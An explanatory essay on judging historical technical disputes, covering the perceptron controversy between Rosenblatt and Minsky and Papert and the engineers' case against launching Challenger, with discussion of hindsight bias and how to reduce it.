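Histories of technical disputes often misstate what each party claimed, even though this seems easier to establish than whether their reasons were good. The perceptron controversy is a good case to practise on, because the participants left plenty of records and the accepted verdict has changed more than once. In the late 1950s and the 1960s, researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) disagreed about neural networks, machines that learn from examples and are loosely modelled on connected brain cells. Their best-known advocate was Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell University, and his best-known critics were Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Minsky and Papert favoured symbolic AI, in which programmers write explicit rules for manipulating symbols.

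The popular story about Minsky and Papert's book *Perceptrons* (1969) is partly wrong in both its claims: that they proved neural networks could not work, and that research then stopped until the 1980s.

### What Minsky and Papert proved

A perceptron consists of threshold units. A threshold unit takes several inputs, each 0 or 1, multiplies each by a number called its weight, and adds up the results. If the total exceeds a threshold, the unit outputs 1 (it "fires"). Otherwise it outputs 0. The perceptron learns by changing its weights when it makes a mistake.

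A unit with two inputs, weights of 1 and a threshold of 1.5 computes "and", because the total exceeds 1.5 only when both inputs are 1. No choice of weights or threshold lets a single unit compute exclusive-or, which should give 1 when exactly one input is 1. If the weights are a and b and the threshold is t, the total is a or b when only one input is on. Both must exceed t, so a + b > 2t. The total is 0 when both inputs are off and a + b when both are on. Neither of these may exceed t, so their sum, also a + b, must be at most 2t, which contradicts a + b > 2t.

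A network can compute exclusive-or with one extra unit between the inputs and the output. This unit fires only when both inputs are on, and its connection to the output has a weight of −2, which cancels the two inputs. Researchers knew this long before 1969. Olazaran (1991) reports that J. K. Hawkins used exclusive-or in a 1961 review to illustrate the limits of single-layer networks. Olazaran's doctoral thesis, *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, is still one of the best sources on the dispute.

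Rosenblatt's first large machine, the Mark 1, already had units between its sensors and its outputs. A 20-by-20 grid of light sensors, the "retina", fed 512 association units, which fed eight output units. Each association unit had fixed connections to at most 40 sensors, and the machine learned only by adjusting the weights between the association units and the outputs. A machine with this layout can compute exclusive-or for two points on its retina if suitable association units are connected to them. *The Perceptron*, an article from the Indian Institute of Science, explains the exclusive-or problem clearly but confuses the Mark 1 with a single unit when it adds that the machine could never solve the problem.

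Minsky and Papert asked the harder question of how many points of the retina a single association unit would need as input. They called the largest such number the order of the perceptron. The perceptron was attractive because it combined many small pieces of local evidence, and it loses that appeal if one unit needs input from nearly every point.

They proved that this happens with parity, which is whether the number of lit points is odd or even. Parity doesn't depend on where the lit points are, so we can average the machine's weights over every rearrangement of the retina's points, and the averaged machine will still give the right answers. Its total depends only on the number of lit points, n. If no unit depends on more than k points, that total is a polynomial in n of degree at most k. As n rises from 0 to N, the size of the retina, the right answer flips at every step, so the total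 has to cross the threshold N times. A polynomial of degree k can do that at most k times, so k must be at least N. On the Mark 1's retina, some unit would have to depend on all 400 points. Exclusive-or is the smallest case, with N = 2.

The other famous result concerns connectedness, the task of saying whether a figure is all in one piece. Minsky and Papert proved that the order it requires grows without limit as the retina grows. For machines whose units each cover only a small circle of the retina, this follows from the same exclusive-or argument. Suitable test figures have three long parallel bars, with a short link at each end joining the middle bar to either the top or the bottom one. The figure is in one piece if the two ends differ and in two pieces if they match. No unit covers both ends, so the machine can only add evidence from the left to evidence from the right, and we have just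 shown that adding cannot produce exclusive-or.

Minsky and Papert also showed that an ordinary computer can test connectedness with a simple program and very little memory. Rosenblatt's colleague David Block, who reviewed the book in 1970, did not dispute the theorems but said they mattered less than Minsky and Papert thought, because people can't see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots either. The cover of *Perceptrons* showed two patterns, one connected and one not, and Block found it virtually impossible to tell by eye which was which. This was a fair reply from someone who wanted to model human perception, but it was less useful to an engineer who wanted a machine that could do the task.

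### What they conjectured, and what Rosenblatt claimed

Everything so far concerns machines with a single layer of adjustable weights. Rosenblatt and others were already trying to build machines with more than one. Minsky and Papert offered no theorem about these multilayer networks. They wrote of "our intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile", and called it an important research problem to confirm or reject that judgement. They allowed that someone might discover a powerful convergence theorem, meaning a proof that a learning method will reach a solution. Olazaran calls this caveat an insurance policy against later discoveries. It was also the proper way to state a conjecture, but people who later cited the book usually left it out.

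Rosenblatt's claims also varied in kind. One was a theorem that if some setting of a perceptron's adjustable weights solves a task, his learning rule will find such a setting after a finite number of corrections. The theorem was true, and Minsky accepted it after initially doubting it.

In 1958 Rosenblatt also presented a simulation on an IBM computer at a press event held by the US Office of Naval Research, which funded his work. After training on 30 to 40 squares, the simulated perceptron correctly classified a square as being on the left or the right in 97 out of 100 trials. It could not have distinguished a square from a triangle in a new position, because its measure of similarity was how much two figures overlapped on the retina.

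The New York Times reported that at the same event he forecast that later perceptrons would recognise people and call out their names. It also reported him as saying that only one more step, though a difficult one, was needed to build a machine that could hear speech in one language and instantly translate it into another. A year later he wrote that his machine was "capable of having original ideas". Critics remembered such statements for decades, and one scientist described him to the historian Pamela McCorduck as a press agent's dream.

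Rosenblatt was much more careful in his technical book of 1962. He listed fifteen unsolved problems, including how to train the earlier layers of a multilayer machine. He described separating a figure from its background, a problem closely related to connectedness, as one of two "most baffling impediments" to progress. He and his critics agreed on this point seven years before *Perceptrons* appeared. He also complained that the popular press had covered his machine with the discretion of "a pack of happy bloodhounds", and cited a Tulsa headline about a Frankenstein monster. A historian can fairly judge him by his own forecasts, but not by press claims like that one.

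### Who was called right, and when

By about 1970, most AI researchers thought Minsky and Papert had shown neural networks to be a dead end. Minsky and Papert had proved their claims about single-layer machines, but on multilayer networks researchers had to choose between the pair's intuition and Block's opinion that the potential of perceptrons was "still mostly unexplored". The success of symbolic AI at the time helped to decide the matter. In 1976 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two of the founders of symbolic AI, counted the absence of specific competing hypotheses as evidence for their approach. But this was weak evidence, because the main competitors had by then given up or lost their funding.

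In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published back-propagation, a method for training multilayer networks. It measures the error in the network's output, passes that error backwards through the connections to work out how much each intermediate unit contributed, and changes every weight slightly to reduce the error. Rosenblatt had used the name and described the basic idea in 1962, but had no procedure that worked reliably. This was partly because his units either fired or did not fire, while Rumelhart and his colleagues used units whose output rises smoothly, so they could calculate the effect of a small change in any weight.

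People now began to say that Rosenblatt had been right about multilayer networks and that Minsky and Papert had been wrong. The theorems still held, since the new networks were not the machines they described. No one had found the powerful convergence theorem that Minsky and Papert had mentioned, either. Back-propagation reduces the error step by step and may get stuck before it reaches the best solution, but it worked well enough, often enough, that researchers used it without such a theorem.

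Minsky and Papert replied in 1988 with a new edition of *Perceptrons* that added a prologue and an epilogue. They maintained that most of their conclusions still held, and doubted that methods that worked on small problems would work on large ones. In *One AI or Many?*, a 1988 essay excerpted on the website The Daily Papert, Papert wrote that people had read the book as proof that the neural network approach was dead, when it demonstrated "something much less than this". At that point the connectionists, as advocates of neural networks were now called, could claim to be right that multilayer networks could learn, and Minsky and Papert could claim to be right that nobody had shown how far the method would go.

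Doubts about whether neural networks could handle large problems lasted longer than the judgement that multilayer networks were sterile. In 2012 a multilayer network trained by back-propagation won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Over the following years, such networks became the dominant method in speech recognition and translation, and they generally improved as researchers made them bigger. Rosenblatt was right in 1958 that learning networks would do things such as recognise people and translate speech, but he was badly wrong about how soon.

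Today's accounts agree that neural networks succeeded but disagree about the effect of the 1969 book. *Minsky and Papert's Analysis*, a chapter of an online university course, says that the theorems were correct and that the way AI researchers interpreted them led people to abandon the field almost completely for over a decade. The Open University tells students more cautiously that people often credit the book with ending the perceptron's generous funding. *We Almost Gave Up On Building Artificial Brains*, an article in the magazine Discover, quotes a different explanation, that nobody in the 1960s could work out how to train multilayer networks. The people who were there mostly gave that explanation too.

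### What the researchers told Olazaran

Mikel Olazaran wrote his thesis at the University of Edinburgh, in the tradition of David Bloor and Harry Collins, and followed the symmetry principle. He read the technical papers, the press coverage and the few existing histories. In the autumn of 1989 he travelled to the United States to interview two officials from the Office of Naval Research and people from both sides, including Minsky. He gathered more recollections by letter. He could not interview Rosenblatt, who had died in 1971, or Block, who had also died.

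Olazaran's interviews contradict the chronology of the popular story, which he called the "official history". The United States had three main neural network projects by the mid-1960s, and two of them changed direction years before *Perceptrons* came out. At Stanford University, Bernard Widrow's group tried repeatedly, by Widrow's account, but failed to find a general way to train more than one layer. They moved to adaptive antennas and filters, where their single-layer methods worked very well. At the nearby Stanford Research Institute, Charles Rosen's group had the same difficulty and was running out of money. Around 1966 it turned to symbolic AI, hired one of Minsky's former students, and began work on a mobile robot called Shakey.

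Widrow told Olazaran that when he first saw Minsky and Papert's book, he thought they had defined the perceptron so narrowly that they could prove it couldn't do anything. He considered the mathematics good but largely irrelevant to the more complicated networks his group had studied. Marvin Denicoff, a naval official, was certain that Rosenblatt had failed to attract more money "well before" the book.

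This doesn't mean Minsky and Papert had no influence. Minsky had argued against perceptrons at conferences since the late 1950s, and the early researchers confirmed to Olazaran that the book's main points were circulating and doing damage years before it appeared. Papert admitted that there was some hostility behind the work, and that he and Minsky wanted to stop funds from going to projects they thought were misguided. The book came too late to have caused the crisis of the mid-1960s, but their arguments were circulating early enough to have done so.

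The revival also changed how people told the story. In 1981, when neural networks were out of favour, Minsky told the journalist Jeremy Bernstein that there had been several thousand papers on perceptrons before 1969, "but our book put a stop to those". In 1988, with networks back in fashion, Papert wrote that other AI researchers had appropriated the book as a proof that networks were universally bad, and that more than half of it described things perceptrons could do. Minsky reportedly said that year that he regretted the book's chilling effect. The book's theorems were the same throughout, but by 1988 the other side seemed to have won, so Minsky and Papert no longer gained by having ended the research.

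AI researchers in 1975 and 1990 were in a similar position to Fischhoff's students, who read the same passage about the Gurkhas with different endings. In 1975 Rosenblatt looked like a showman whom two mathematicians had exposed, but by 1990 he looked like a pioneer they had treated unfairly. Olazaran held his interviews after the revival had begun, so they are open to the same distortion, unlike Collins's early interviews with the gravitational-wave physicists. The strongest part of Olazaran's case is therefore the documents from before 1969, especially Hawkins's review, Rosenblatt's list of problems and a 1965 book in which Nils Nilsson, of Rosen's group, admitted that there was no efficient way to train a second layer.

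Olazaran's theory is less convincing than his history. In his thesis he argues that nothing in Minsky and Papert's criticism was intrinsically compelling, and that it came to seem superior because the controversy ended. In a chapter on the same history, Olazaran (1993) quotes Donald MacKenzie's principle that there are always grounds for challenging a claim to knowledge. There may have been grounds for challenging the importance of parity, as Block did, but it is hard to see any for challenging the proof. Researchers who left because they could not train a second layer also had a technical reason for leaving, whatever else influenced them.

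### Could networks have succeeded twenty years earlier?

According to the official history, *Perceptrons* set neural network research back by most of two decades. Few who repeat that history seem to have read the book, and Minsky joked in 1994 that its role was like that of the Necronomicon, the imaginary book of magic in horror stories that people cite but never read. Most of the book is a mathematical theory of what certain machines can represent. Only two of its fourteen chapters deal with learning, and it contains no experiments. Anyone who argues that it caused the delay has to show that neural networks could have worked in the 1960s if people had kept trying.

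They would have needed a training method first. One was within reach, since control engineers were using somewhat similar techniques in the 1960s. Paul Werbos developed an equivalent of back-propagation in the 1970s and, by his own account, offered it to Minsky, who was not interested. But Widrow had strong reasons to look for such a method and did not find one, so more money for the existing groups might not have produced it sooner.

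Rough arithmetic suggests that the hardware of 1964 was fast enough for a small but striking demonstration of back-propagation. Several of the networks that impressed people in the late 1980s and early 1990s had about 20,000 weights or fewer. Back-propagation takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each example, or 120,000 operations for a network with 20,000 weights. The fastest computer of 1964, the CDC 6600, could do about three million operations a second, so it could have processed about 25 examples a second, or two million a day.

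The computing power of the time would not have been enough for much more. TD-Gammon, a network that learned in the early 1990s to play backgammon at close to the level of the best human players, needed about 20 trillion operations. The CDC 6600, which cost several million dollars, would have needed eleven weeks for a single training run. A special-purpose machine might have been faster, and Rosen's group had already built one that stored its weights in magnetic cores. But a network uses nearly all its weights to produce each answer, so it made poorer use of scarce memory than a short program that reused the same few instructions. For most practical jobs of the 1970s, such as payroll or controlling a motor, conventional programs were far cheaper.

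Someone could probably have demonstrated a useful multilayer network ten or fifteen years before 1986. But the successes after 2012 depended on millions of examples and on computers many orders of magnitude faster than any in 1970, and no verdict on a book could have supplied either. As with Chang's argument about phlogiston, nobody can rerun history to check, but the gap in data and computing speed rules out the stronger versions of the story.

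### A test for whether a dispute is over

The dispute over neural networks was not over in 1975, although almost nobody in AI was defending them and a historian writing then could easily have concluded that it was. The philosopher Ernan McMullin's 1987 essay on how scientific controversies end helps avoid this mistake by distinguishing three endings. In a resolution, evidence and argument bring the participants to agree. In a closure, something else ends the dispute, such as an authority's ruling or a loss of funds. In an abandonment, people lose interest, retire or die, and the question remains unanswered.

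Sociologists use "closure" more broadly than McMullin does, for the point when a community stops treating a question as disputed, whether or not the evidence decided it. His narrower kind can be called "closure from outside". All the ways he describes a dispute ending can look the same to a later reader, who sees only that the arguments stopped.

To tell whether a dispute was resolved or people only stopped arguing, the historian should take one claim at a time and ask whether anyone with relevant knowledge still defends it. If nobody does, the historian should find out why its defenders gave it up. If they did so because of evidence they accepted as relevant, that suggests the dispute was resolved. If they had other reasons, the historian should look for a result that would have revived the claim and check whether anyone had shown such a result to be impossible. If nobody had, the dispute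 is still unresolved.

In 1975, the claim that multilayer networks could learn useful things would not have counted as settled by this test. Widrow's and Rosen's groups had abandoned it. Outside factors also helped close the question for Rosenblatt. He never obtained a security clearance, because of his involvement in a peace movement during the Korean War. The Office of Naval Research had grants of perhaps $40,000 or $50,000 to give, while the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency, which could spend millions, backed symbolic AI. Minsky and Papert had said in print that a good way of training more than one layer would reopen the question, and nobody had shown that such a method was impossible. A historian could have seen all this in 1975 without knowing about back-propagation.

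A test devised after the event will naturally fit the case it came from, so it is worth trying on another. Most physicists considered the dispute over Weber's claim to have detected gravitational waves resolved, although he never gave up the claim. One person's refusal to concede does not keep a question open if he can't answer the objection. The programming error and the mismatched clocks, which did most to turn other physicists against Weber's claim, were faults that his own methods required him to avoid.

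Applied to the perceptron controversy as it stands in 2026, the test gives a different answer for each claim.

| Claim | How the argument ended | Standing in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptrons with only local units cannot compute parity or connectedness on large retinas | Resolution, by proof | True |
| Multilayer networks are a sterile extension | Abandonment and closure from outside by about 1970, reopened in 1986, resolution after 2012 | False |
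| Networks can match human reasoning without built-in symbolic machinery | It has not ended | Open |
| *Perceptrons* stopped neural network research | Historians and participants still differ | Doubtful as the main cause |

### Writing the verdict down

A history of AI written today might include the sentence "Minsky and Papert were wrong about neural networks." The claim that they were right would have drawn no comment in 1975. Both claims can be corrected in the same way.

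The writer should begin by quoting the claim, preferably from the person's own writing. In 1970 Life magazine quoted Minsky as predicting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being within three to eight years, but Minsky denied saying it. A historian who uses the prediction has to report the denial too, and the same problem arises with disputed attributions in debates about AI safety. Rosenblatt's forecasts about speech and faces also come from a reporter's account, although he does not seem to have disowned them.

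The next step is to date the claim. Rosenblatt sounds reckless in 1958 and careful in 1962, so a critic or an admirer can choose the year that suits their view of him. Dates matter even more for recollections, as Minsky's remarks of 1981 and 1988 show.

The writer should next separate what was proved from what was conjectured. Minsky and Papert proved theorems about parity and connectedness. They also made a conjecture about multilayer networks, which they labeled as such. Most of the later confusion came from readers who treated the conjecture as if it had been proved. The writer should also state the scope of each claim. The theorems cover machines with one layer of adjustable weights and limits on the inputs each unit can receive, so describing them as results about "neural networks" is far too broad. The claim "cannot compute exclusive-or" is true of a single threshold unit but not of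 the Mark 1.

Finally, a verdict needs a date, because it rests on what people knew when they gave it. An honest verdict from 1975 would have read: "Minsky and Papert have proved that single-layer perceptrons have serious limits. They suspect that multilayer networks will be no better, and nobody yet knows how to train one well enough to find out." Only the last clause would need correcting today. A 2026 verdict could read: "In 1969 Minsky and Papert proved limits on single-layer perceptrons that still hold. They also judged, without proof, that multilayer networks would be a sterile extension, and by the 2010s it was clear that they were wrong."

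## Reconstructing what could have been known

It can be hard to establish what people knew when they made a decision, even when they argued for one evening and a presidential commission questioned them within weeks. On 27 January 1986, engineers and managers in three American states discussed by telephone whether cold weather would make it dangerous to launch the space shuttle Challenger the next morning. The managers decided to launch. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, and all seven people aboard died.

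Nearly everyone now agrees that the engineers who opposed the launch were right. People still disagree about how well the evidence supported them that evening, and about whether a better argument would have stopped the launch.

### The argument about the O-rings

Morton Thiokol, a company in Utah, built the shuttle's two booster rockets. Each booster was a stack of segments, and two rubber-like O-rings, a primary and a secondary as backup, sealed each joint between segments. At ignition, the pressure inside the rocket bent the joint open slightly, and the rings had a fraction of a second to move and fill the gap. On several flights, hot gas had eaten into a ring (erosion) or escaped past one before it sealed (blow-by).

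Roger Boisjoly, Arnold Thompson and other Thiokol engineers argued that cold would make the rings stiff and slow to seal. Boisjoly later compared using a cold ring to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. In 1985 Thiokol had told NASA that the secondary ring would seal during the first 170 milliseconds after ignition, but had only a slight chance of sealing after 330. If the cold delayed the primary ring for too long, the joint might have no working seal.

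The forecast for launch time was 26 to 29°F (about −3 to −2°C). Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended waiting until the O-rings reached 53°F (12°C), their lowest temperature on any earlier flight. The evidence for a cold-weather danger was mixed, judging by the testimony in the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986) and a later paper by Robison, Boisjoly and colleagues (2002).

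| Evidence that Thiokol's engineers had | Did it suggest that cold was dangerous? |
|---|---|
| January 1985 flight, rings at about 53°F: gas passed the primary ring in two joints and left jet-black grease around 80 and 110 degrees of the circle | Yes. It was the worst blow-by in a joint of this type, on the coldest flight. |
| October 1985 flight, rings at about 75°F: light grey traces around 30 to 40 degrees of the circle | Partly. There was less blow-by, but it showed that a ring could leak in warm weather. |
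| Laboratory test of a ring between two plates: no loss of contact at 100°F, 2.4 seconds at 75°F, over ten minutes at 50°F | Yes, although real rings had sealed at temperatures where this one did not. |
| Four rockets fired on the ground, rings at 47 to 50°F: no leaks | No |
| Two tests of a ring under pressure at 30°F: it sealed | No, but the ring was in a test device and not in a real joint. |

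Managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which oversaw the boosters, objected to the 53°F limit. Someone on the line pointed out that the October flight had leaked at 75°F. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project, said that NASA had no launch rule about joint temperature, and that Thiokol was proposing one on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without one. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, was "appalled" by the recommendation, but said he would not launch against Thiokol's advice. When they asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't. NASA officials later said that the data "didn't hold together", as the Los Angeles Times reported in *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says*.

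Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. They discussed tests in which a ring had sealed even after engineers cut an eighth of an inch out of it. Thompson sketched the joint for them again and Boisjoly showed them photographs of the soot, but both gave up when they saw that nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, the most senior manager present, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then reversed the recommendation without polling the engineers.

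The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers dropped their objection to launching Challenger to accommodate a major customer. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, instead said that the company normally had to convince NASA that a booster was ready to fly, but that evening he found himself trying to prove that it would fail, and he could not.

Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that no such proof was possible. Five joints held the next day and only one leaked, so a proof that they would all fail would have been wrong. The engineers claimed only that the launch would take the rings well outside the conditions in which they had flown before, and that nobody knew how much worse they would perform. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, told the Rogers Commission that the data were "not totally conclusive"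 but showed "things going in the wrong direction". That seems a fair description. The data were only weak evidence that the joint would fail, but they were a good reason to wait for warmer weather.

### Tufte's scatterplot

Edward Tufte, an authority on statistical graphics, blamed the engineers' presentation. In *Visual Explanations* (1997), he wrote that they had the correct theory but failed to display the evidence for it. Their 13 charts gave the temperatures of only two of the 24 earlier flights, and none set temperature against O-ring damage.

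Tufte drew the missing chart himself, a scatterplot of each flight's temperature against a score for the damage to its rings. The January 1985 flight scores 11 and the October flight 4. The pattern is clear only because he included the flights without damage. Damage occurred on all four flights below 65°F, but on only three of the 19 warmer ones with surviving records. Someone who looked only at the damaged flights would have seen damage at both ends of the temperature range and might have decided that temperature didn't matter. A teaching note from the University of Waterloo uses the case to warn students about judging a trend from part of the data. Tufte thought that with the right chart, "no one would have dared to risk the Challenger in such cold weather".

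Robison and colleagues reply that the engineers could not have drawn this chart. Boisjoly is one of the four authors, so the paper is partly a defence of his own conduct. By their account, the engineers knew the O-ring temperatures for only two flights. In September 1985 Boisjoly had listed launch temperatures among the information he wanted, but nobody supplied them. They also say that Tufte measured the wrong thing. His score combines erosion, heating and blow-by, but the engineers cared most about how much gas had got past the rings, because they feared that a cold ring would not seal at all. They also accuse him of mixing ring temperatures for two flights with air temperatures for the rest, although he labelled them all as joint temperatures.

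The air temperature at launch can differ greatly from the temperature of the O-rings. In January 1985 the shuttle had stood in the cold for days, so its rings were at about 53°F at launch even though the air had warmed to 64°F. If the engineers had hurriedly plotted air temperatures, the flight that worried them most would have appeared at a mild 64°F.

A historian also has to ask what the engineers could reasonably have found out that day. They met about the forecast at 2:30 p.m. Florida time and began presenting just over six hours later, with some charts still handwritten. They could probably have got the air temperatures, since a call to the launch centre was enough to get the forecast, but they could hardly have worked out ring temperatures for 22 more flights, because that required knowing how long each shuttle had stood on the pad and in what weather.

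Tufte's criticism is therefore unfair to the engineers if it is about that evening, but it is stronger if it is about the previous year. Boisjoly had suspected the cold since January 1985. The shuttle flew nine more times before Challenger's last launch, and nobody at Thiokol or NASA seems to have compared the flights by temperature. The two organisations could have known about the pattern, even if the people on the telephone could not have discovered it in time.

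The content of Boisjoly's request is also less certain than the 2002 paper suggests. He testified in 1986 that when NASA pressed him for more data that evening, he replied that he and Thompson had been trying to get data on the rings' resilience since October. That differs from a request for launch temperatures, though he may have made both. The September list would settle the matter.

The chart also might not have stopped the launch. Mulloy and Hardy thought that one working ring was enough, and that the secondary would seal if the primary was slow. A chart showing more damage in cold weather would not have refuted this reasoning, and it would still have included the leak at 75°F.

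### Why the managers thought it was safe

The Commission blamed Marshall's managers for not passing on what they knew about the hazard. *Power to Explore*, NASA's history of the Marshall center, says this interpretation has dominated later accounts, and that journalists and academics have mainly added analysis to confirm it.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan began her study expecting to find that managers had broken safety rules under pressure to launch. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she concluded that they had largely followed the rules. She called what went wrong the normalisation of deviance. When engineers found damage that the design did not allow for, they studied it, explained it, judged it acceptable and then came to expect it. On her account, both Thiokol's engineers and NASA's managers took part in this.

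Documents from before the accident support her on that point. On 19 August 1985, managers from Thiokol and Marshall told NASA headquarters it was safe to keep flying if every joint passed a leak check at 200 pounds per square inch. In December, McDonald wrote to ask NASA to close the O-ring problem in its tracking system, although he noted a full solution was some time away. Seven weeks later, he argued at the launch site for a delay and told NASA's managers he would not want to have to explain the launch to a board of inquiry.

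Boisjoly's best-known warning is a memo of 31 July 1985, which the Rogers Commission quotes. He wrote that if the gas in a joint between segments behaved as it had in a nozzle joint that spring, the result would be "a catastrophe of the highest order-loss of human life". He was right about the danger, but the passages the Commission quotes do not mention cold. Thiokol told Marshall in August that the O-rings' resilience depended on temperature, then left temperature out of a presentation on the O-rings in September. A reader who knows that the launch morning was cold can easily read a warning about cold into Boisjoly's memo.

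Knowing the outcome can also make a measurement look more important than it did at the time. Between seven and nine on the morning of the Challenger launch, a crew inspecting for ice measured surface temperatures of about 8°F near the bottom of the right-hand booster and about 25°F on the left-hand one. They did not report the readings because no launch rule covered surface temperatures. The joint that leaked was near the bottom of the right-hand booster, and to anyone who knows this, 8°F looks like the most important measurement of the day.

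Vaughan's account explains why the managers thought the risk was acceptable, but it doesn't show that they had good reason to. Some evidence against them dates from June 1985, when engineers took apart a booster from an April flight. Gas had eroded a primary ring in the nozzle joint by 0.171 inches and damaged the secondary ring too. According to the managers' analysis, a ring that sealed could lose no more than 0.090 inches. Mulloy said this ring had never sealed, and that a leak check had missed the problem because the pressure was too low. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, told him that if the analysis had failed for the nozzle joint, he should have suspected it for the joints between segments as well. Someone could have made the same objection six months before the accident. Mulloy had placed a formal constraint on launches because of the damage, but then waived it six times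 in a row.

Officials' later statements about what they would have done are weaker evidence. William Lucas, the director of Marshall, told the Commission that he would have objected to the launch if he had known that almost all Thiokol's engineers opposed it. But at about five on the morning of the launch, his staff told him that some people at Thiokol had first recommended not launching below 53°F. He did not pass this on, though his staff had also shown him a signed document from Thiokol in favour of launching. When he testified about how he would have responded to a warning, he already knew that the warning had been justified.

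### A probability worked out three years later

In *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (1989), the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley estimated the risk of the Challenger launch using only data from the 23 earlier flights with usable records. They mainly used logistic regression, fitting a curve for how the probability of O-ring damage changes with temperature. They estimated that the chance of a catastrophic joint failure was at least 13% at 31°F, the temperature at launch, and about 2% at 60°F.

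If 13% is about right, most shuttles launched in such weather would have survived, and accounts that call the accident inevitable are wrong. The decision to launch still looks bad, because waiting for a warmer day would have delayed the flight but removed most of the risk of killing seven people.

The data came from before the accident, but the statisticians chose their question after it, when they knew that an O-ring had failed and that the Commission blamed the cold. In January 1986 the engineers suspected other causes as well, including the putty that protected the rings and the leak check, since testing at higher pressure could push a ring out of position. The estimate also extends the curve to a temperature 22 degrees below that of any earlier flight. It shows what someone could have learned from the record if they had known what to look for, which is more than anyone could fairly have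 expected of Boisjoly that evening.

People at NASA were also unlikely to attempt such a calculation. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) describes the agency's resistance to estimating risks as probabilities and quotes NASA's former head of reliability, Will Willoughby, as saying that "statistics don't count for anything".

### How far the outcome counts as evidence

The philosopher Brian Hedden argues in *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias* that people who learn of an outcome are often right to revise their opinion of how strongly the earlier evidence pointed to it. In his view, a historian judging what the engineers' evidence supported can therefore make a mistake by trying to forget that the joint failed.

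He begins with a definition. Suppose that a historian is judging how strongly someone's evidence supported a hypothesis H, on a scale from 0 to 1. Call this degree of support S, and the historian's average expectation of it E(S). The historian has hindsight bias if

E(S | H) > E(S),

which means that they expect a higher degree of support if they take H to be true than if they don't know. Hedden also gives a version in which the historian becomes more confident that S was above some threshold, and his argument applies equally to both. By this definition, any upward revision is hindsight bias. Psychologists usually keep the term for overrating, so some of the disagreement is about words. The rest is about how large a revision the outcome justifies.

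Hedden gives two reasons why some revision is justified. One is that a historian rarely has all the evidence that the people involved had. Boisjoly had inspected the joints after flights and seen the soot himself, and his charts could not convey everything he noticed. Evidence points towards the truth more often than away from it, so the fact that a joint failed makes it a little more likely that whatever else he saw pointed to failure.

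The other reason applies even to a historian who has all the evidence, because it can be hard to tell what evidence supports. Hedden imagines someone analysing data on a chemical and a rare cancer who can't remember how to write one step of the formula. Depending on how they write it, the formula gives an exposed person either a 99.9% or a 0.1% chance of getting the cancer. If an exposed person then gets it, 99.9% is almost certainly the figure the data supported all along.

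He supports this with a point about probability. Most philosophers who have discussed the question think that if you learn that your evidence supports a claim more strongly than you had realised, you should become more confident in it. Whenever A makes B more probable, B also makes A more probable, so learning that the claim is true should make you more confident that the evidence supported it.

An example shows how large the revision should be. Suppose a historian has read the record of a dispute and thinks it equally likely that the record supported failure to degree 0.2 or 0.8, so the expected support is 0.5. If we treat the degree of support as the probability of failure that an ideal reader would have inferred from the record, then failure was four times as probable if the degree was 0.8 as if it was 0.2. On learning of the failure, the historian should therefore be 80% confident in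 0.8 and 20% confident in 0.2, which raises the expected support to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. A historian who stays at 0.5 has ignored some evidence, and if the historian moves to 0.85 instead, the excess of 0.17 is bias.

On the same assumption, the expected support should always rise by the variance of the support divided by its mean. Here the variance is 0.09, so the increase is 0.09 ÷ 0.5 = 0.18. If the historian had studied the record closely enough to narrow the possibilities to 0.45 and 0.55, the expected support should rise only from 0.5 to 0.505. Learning the outcome should therefore change someone's estimate much less if they know the record well than if they have only skimmed it.

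By this rule, even the average rise of 10.8 points among Fischhoff's students might be partly reasonable. From a base of about 25%, a rise of that size would be right if the students were unsure of their own estimates by about 16 points either way.

The rule also limits what anyone can conclude from the loss of Challenger. A historian who thought the record equally supported a 2% and a 24% chance of failure would start at 13% and should move to about 22% after learning of the accident, a considerable increase that still doesn't make the accident likely.

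Hedden calls his defence partial. He accepts that people may revise their opinions by more than the outcome warrants, or for bad reasons, such as a need for closure or a wish to protect their self-esteem. The revision should go the other way if someone has been systematically planting misleading evidence. He also admits he can't prove that a perfectly rational person could be unsure what a body of evidence supports. If such a person would always know this, the cancer example would not apply to them, though it would still apply to ordinary historians.

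To work out how far to adjust their judgment for hindsight, historians need to know what they thought before they learned the outcome, but hardly anyone who studies Challenger had formed a view of the dispute before learning that the shuttle was lost.

### Reducing the bias

To reduce hindsight bias, psychologists most often suggest considering the opposite, which means thinking of reasons why a different outcome might have been reasonable to expect. In a 1988 experiment by Hal Arkes and his colleagues, neuropsychologists who were asked to give a reason why each of several possible diagnoses might be correct showed less hindsight bias than those who were not. But Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker found in 2002 that the method can backfire. People asked for ten ways in which events might have turned out differently found the task hard and took the difficulty as a sign that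 the real outcome had been inevitable. A historian of Challenger would do better to write down only the two or three best reasons for expecting a safe launch, such as the successful ground firings at 47 to 50°F.

Hiding the outcome from the assessor, where possible, is more dependable because people can't be swayed by an outcome they don't know, as with the uninformed groups in Fischhoff's experiments. Hedden mentions that legal scholars have considered hiding outcomes from jurors in negligence cases. A historian could ask a colleague to remove the names and dates from the file on a failed launch, mix it with files on successful launches, and give them all to an engineer to assess. This would not work for Challenger, since most engineers would recognise the O-rings and the cold morning.

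Hedden thinks such measures may make judgements less accurate because they discard evidence that the outcome provides. An assessor can avoid most of that loss by writing down a range of estimates, and their confidence in each, before learning the outcome. They can then revise their judgement in light of the outcome, but only as far as that range justifies.

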